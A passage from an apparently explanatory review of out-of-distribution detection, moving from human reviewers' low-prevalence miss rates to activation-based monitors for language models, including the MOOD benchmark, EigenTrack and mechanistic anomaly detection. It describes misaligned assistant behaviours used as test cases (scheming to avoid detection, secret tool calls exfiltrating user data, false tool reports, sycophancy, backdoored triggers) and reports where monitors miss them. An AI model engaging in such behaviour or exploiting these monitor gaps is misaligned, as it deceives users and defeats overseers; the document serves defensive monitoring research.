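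| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The model was less accurate on OOD cases in all three tasks, but so were the participants in the two tasks about defendants. Handing the OOD cases to participants would have raised accuracy by 0.9 points in one task and lowered it in the other two. Even with the model's help, participants did not significantly outperform the model alone on OOD cases, although the gap between them was usually smaller than on ID cases.

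People were also inconsistent about when to distrust the model. They agreed with its wrong predictions less often on OOD cases than on ID cases in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the biography task. The models were linear and the participants were not judges, so experts with better information might do better.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a similar test with images. They asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, 12 of which had severe blur, snow or frost added (a covariate shift). Participants saw either no predictions, the classifier's top prediction, its top ten, or a prediction set. A prediction set is a list of labels that is longer when the classifier's uncertainty is higher, and it is built to contain the right label 95% of the time on ID images.

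Participants were less accurate with prediction sets than with the top predictions on ordinary photographs, but more accurate with the sets on corrupted ones. Participants also relied too much on the classifier's predictions, even when its confidence was misleading. That is a concern for OOD review, where the classifier's answer is often wrong. Both ImageNet inspections also showed annotators a model's suggestions, which help people remember the classes but may steer them towards one.

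### Missing what is rare

Reviewers who know what to look for still overlook it more often when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital's breast-cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers mixed 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

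The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven in the later session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists knew the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. Laboratory studies also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in at most 10% of displays. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing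 Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

OOD inputs can be this rare in a review queue. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 7% of the flagged inputs and 0.6% of the accepted ones were OOD. Finding a small tumour is a different task from recognising that a whole image is unfamiliar, so the same miss rates may not apply. If they do, the spot checks that Vishwakarma and colleagues use to estimate misses would be affected most. Suppose a detector misses 5% of OOD inputs, and reviewers overlook 30% of those in the spot checks. Even if reviewers recognise every flagged OOD input, the estimated miss rate would be about 3.6% instead of 5%, and the system might raise its threshold when it should not.

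*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that forced people to wait before answering or showed them which parts of the display they had not looked at, neither of which solved the problem. Asking people which item looked most like the target did remove the low-prevalence effect, but the effect returned when a second question asked whether that item really was the target, which is similar to what a reviewer has to decide.

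Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, which are extra displays that contain a target and are followed by feedback showing where it was. Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In one experiment, people looked for a rare T or O among similar letters. With probes mixed in, they found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

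The same approach could work for OOD review: adding known OOD inputs to the queue as probes would also measure how many OOD inputs reviewers miss. But in another experiment with 160 people, probes helped only with the kinds of target they contained. When every probe showed a T, people got no better at finding an O. Probes made from last year's OOD inputs might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a new kind.

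According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, software that points out suspicious areas reduces misses of rare cancers when it is accurate, but people miss more cancers when it is wrong. A reviewer who trusts an OOD detector may likewise look less carefully at the inputs it accepts.

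## Flags from the hidden activations of language models

Unfamiliar inputs are easy to define for a cat-dog classifier but harder to define for a chat assistant, which has no list of classes. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of text (pretraining), then on example conversations and human feedback (post-training). Nobody can easily check whether a request resembles something in all that text.

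Developers also care less about unusual requests than about an assistant misbehaving in ways its safety training did not cover. An ordinary request can lead to an unfamiliar reply, so a detector has to process both.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer outputs a sequence of activation vectors, one per token. In most chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole conversation.

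### Distance from a chosen set of requests

One solution is to pick a limited set of conversations and treat only those as in-distribution. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, tried this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers used ordinary requests for help as the ID data and tested whether harmful requests stood out. With $v$ for a request's activations at one layer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the ID activations, their score is

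$$s(x) = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu) - (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (v-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variances and drops the correlations. The subtraction leaves mainly the unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An input one unit above the mean on both scores −0.9, while an input one unit above on the first and one below on the second scores 18.

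The best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful requests raised it to 94%. With the same number of examples, a model 4,000 times smaller, with 13 million parameters, reached 86%, about the same as the larger model without examples.

### The Misalignment Out Of Distribution benchmark

Existing safety classifiers are hard to test on unfamiliar failures, because their training data may already include any failure a researcher can think of. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), is unrelated to the 2021 image detector with the same acronym, which chooses a layer by file size.

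The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from the data Anthropic released with its 2022 paper. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harm, and another rated them. The set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests:

- jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, for example by writing them in a simple code
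- false reports about tools, such as telling the user that a playlist exists after the function that creates it returned an error
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing the user's data to somebody
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful goal and how to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy
- controlling replies, which subtly push the user into harmful behaviour

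In the last three kinds, the prompts resemble those in the training set and only the replies are unfamiliar.

Feng and colleagues accept that pretraining probably covered some of these failures but argue that models learn what is acceptable mainly in post-training. If pretraining helps more than they think, failures that nobody has written about would be harder to detect than the benchmark suggests.

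Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They add one or both of two OOD scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, computed on the guard model's final hidden layer at the last token, so it works even if the assistant's activations are unavailable. The second is perplexity, which is high when a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations assigns the tokens low probability.

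The combined score is

$$s(x) = s_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, s_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

with the largest weight $\lambda$ that does not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. No OOD examples are needed to set it. The threshold produces false flags on 1% of safe ID conversations.

The table gives recall, the percentage of failures flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Feng and colleagues include both familiar kinds of unsafe conversation and the seven unseen kinds in their average recall.

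| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, as in training | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
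| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Adding both scores raised average recall by about seven points overall and about eight on the unseen kinds alone. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. Even the best monitor missed nearly half of the scheming conversations, although the assistant's written reasoning in those conversations openly describes a harmful plan. It also missed almost all the failures involving tools or code.

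Perplexity did badly on tool failures because few of their tokens are unusual. If 5 of 200 tokens have a perplexity of 100 and the rest have 5, the average is only 7.4. Flattery affects the whole reply, so it raises the average more.

To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in a larger guard model's activations. In-distribution conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also fell near the line, and the distance added relatively little for them. Tool failures and insecure code lay farther away and had the largest relative gains, but from a starting point near zero. They suggest that the model had collapsed distinctions it did not need in training, as Li and colleagues' small classifier did with cats and dogs.

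The Mahalanobis combination also did better with the guard model's last token, averaging 44.8%, than with the mean over all tokens, which averaged 39.3%. One reason is that training attaches the guard model's safety verdict to the last token.

### Comparison with larger guard models and more training data

Feng and colleagues report that OOD detection helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3%. Adding both OOD scores raised this to 36.7%, while a guard model with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0% without them.

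This result does not hold for Gemma. The smallest Gemma monitor reached 34.8% recall with both scores, while a guard model four and a half times larger reached 38.8% without them. On the largest Gemma model, adding both scores raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, though adding the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit this model well.

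The gain also depends on the threshold. In a separate calculation for Gemma 2 9B, using both scores improved recall by 6.1 points when the threshold flagged 2% of safe conversations, but by only 1.8 points when it flagged 0.5%. A company with many millions of conversations might well need the stricter threshold.

Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. For each test set, the team trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six test sets. With Gemma 2 9B, recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, compared with 51.4% using the OOD scores. Average recall over the seven unseen kinds was about 52%, compared with 39% for the monitor with both OOD scores. Some of this improvement comes from overlap between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%. The team concludes that varied training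 data alone is not a reliable solution. It seems at least as useful as OOD detection here, though, and developers could use both.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard model alone flagged none of the benchmark's 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding perplexity raised the rate of false flags to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The same monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far more sensitive to a change of language than to some real failures.

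Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used for the Mahalanobis distance. The false flags fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the detector uses 40,000 conversations, and Swahili shifts the activations by 100 standard deviations in one direction. This adds $100^2 = 10{,}000$ to the squared distance. If 20 of those conversations are in Swahili, the variance in that direction increases from 1 to about $1 + \frac{20}{40{,}000} \times 100^2 = 6$, so the same shift adds only about 1,700.

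The larger variance also applies to harmful conversations in Swahili, so the repair could make some of them harder to detect. The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't test this.

Feng and colleagues propose that a flag should either block the reply or send the conversation to the model's developers. If a developer finds the conversation harmless, it would be added to the training data so that similar conversations no longer cause flags. They did not test this with reviewers, and the Swahili experiment assumes someone has already recognised the 20 conversations as safe.

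Reviewers could have many flags to check. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 failures, spread evenly over the eight kinds in the table, and 5,000 harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language, and the rest are ordinary. At the rates above, the Mahalanobis monitor would flag about 9,940 ordinary conversations, 4,920 in the unfamiliar language and 448 failures. Only 3% of the flags would be correct. Even without the false flags for unfamiliar language, there would be more than 20 false flags for every failure found.

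*Hodoscope* (2026) presents another way to choose what people review, which is to summarise the actions of AI agents and look for behaviour more common in one group than in others, such as one model compared with its predecessors. People then decide whether the behaviour is a problem. Comparing groups avoids having to define what is unfamiliar to a single model, though the method doesn't use hidden activations.

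### EigenTrack and the spectrum of recent tokens

The OOD scores in the benchmark measure distance and improbability, not feature complexity. The closest complexity method for language models is *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), which tracks the spectrum of the activations while the model writes its answer.

1. At each generated token $t$, join the activations of several layers into one vector $v_t$.
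2. Stack the vectors for the latest $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H_t$, and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$.
3. Convert them to eigenvalues, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N$, and summarise these in 22 numbers. They include the largest eigenvalues, gaps such as $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, the spectral entropy, and the difference from the spectrum of pure noise.
4. Move the window forward and repeat.
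5. Feed the sequence of summaries to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score for how anomalous the answer is.

The spectral entropy gives the window's effective rank, which here describes how activations vary between tokens instead of between positions in an image.

Ettori and colleagues plot these numbers and find that the largest eigenvalues and the spectral entropy both rise when a model hallucinates, meaning that it makes things up. Both can rise if the total also grows, although a dominant first eigenvalue normally lowers the entropy. For example, eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 3.0, while 8, 6, 5 and 5 have a larger maximum but are more even, so their effective rank is 3.9. A detector based on the largest eigenvalue could therefore classify an answer as simpler when one based on the entropy classifies it as more complex.

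The plots do not show OOD questions separately. The OOD detection test used general-knowledge questions from the WebQuestions dataset as ID data and legal questions from Eurlex as OOD data. Ettori and colleagues state that the models had not seen the legal questions in pretraining, which is hard to verify. The table gives AUROC in percent for three sizes of LLaMa, a family of language models. ODIN is a refinement of softmax confidence.

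| Score | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 85.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Cosine distance | 81.9 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| Energy | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| ODIN | 80.1 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Softmax confidence | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

EigenTrack's AUROC ranged from 85.5% to 95.8% across the seven models tested, but on the largest LLaMa model it beat plain cosine distance by only 0.4 points.

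EigenTrack also has an advantage over the other scores in the table because its recurrent network learns from labelled examples of both ordinary and anomalous answers, while the others use no OOD examples. The network learns from the labels whether high or low complexity should cause a flag, so nobody has to decide this beforehand. But a network trained on legal questions may learn only to recognise legal questions. The results come from only one pair of datasets, so they do not show whether EigenTrack would detect a kind of input missing from its training examples.

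No single spectral measure seems to be enough. On the 7B model, the best combination of three measures had an AUROC of 80.7%, well below that of cosine distance. EigenTrack also needs the model to start answering before it can work. In the hallucination tests, its AUROC was near chance at first and rose sharply within the first few tokens.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that does not need labelled attacks. It computes the change in activations from each layer to the next and combines the changes at all layers with a Mahalanobis distance. Like BLOOD, it is based on the assumption that familiar inputs pass smoothly from layer to layer. It measures how far the activations move, whereas BLOOD measures how much they would change in response to a small disturbance. BLOOD did better than softmax confidence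 on most text tasks but usually did worse than the Mahalanobis distance.

### Whether the model is behaving normally for the usual reasons

A model may reply well to an unfamiliar conversation and badly to a familiar one, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, proposed looking for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the training examples, it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. On a later input, it may predict the same picture because somebody will tamper with the cameras.

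In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) gave two reasons why ordinary outlier detection on activations is not enough. It treats all directions as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that depend on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. ARC's proposal has four steps.

1. Collect inputs on which the model is known to behave as intended.
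2. Find an explanation of why it does well on them, in terms of features computed from its activations.
3. For a new input that also gets a good result, use only those features to predict how well the model will do.
4. If they do not predict the good result, flag the input, because the model must have reached it in some other way.

This approach might not flag the change to Swahili if the explanation for a good answer did not depend on the language. It could also produce false flags. If a thief tries an unfamiliar tool and fails, the AI may correctly predict that the diamond will stay, but for reasons that the old explanation does not cover.

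No working version of the method exists, but Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors on a similar problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions with new names.

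Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral 7B and 74.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Several detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the detectors' average AUROC was 90.9% on Mistral but 49.4% on Llama, even though Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

One of the detectors comes close to a complexity score. It counts the sparse autoencoder features that an input activates but no trusted example activated. Its average on Llama was 73.7%, almost the same as that of the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROCs of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers.

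Johnston and colleagues also tried to address the first of Neyman's objections. They estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer and looked for outliers in those effects. With the Mahalanobis distance, this method scored 82.7% on Mistral and 63.9% on Llama, slightly better than using the activations on one model and much worse on the other. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed, but a simple combination of the two did not improve the average.

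Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a second model instead of with an explanation. They train a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. A hidden behaviour should be absent from this copy, so a prompt that triggers it should produce a large gap between the two models' activations. The method requires a suitable public model but no advance knowledge of the trigger.

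In a recent overview of its research, ARC lists its original proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, as optional and "mostly on the back burner". The overview's author writes that nobody has yet stated the hope behind it as a precise mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations of neural networks at all, and puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.
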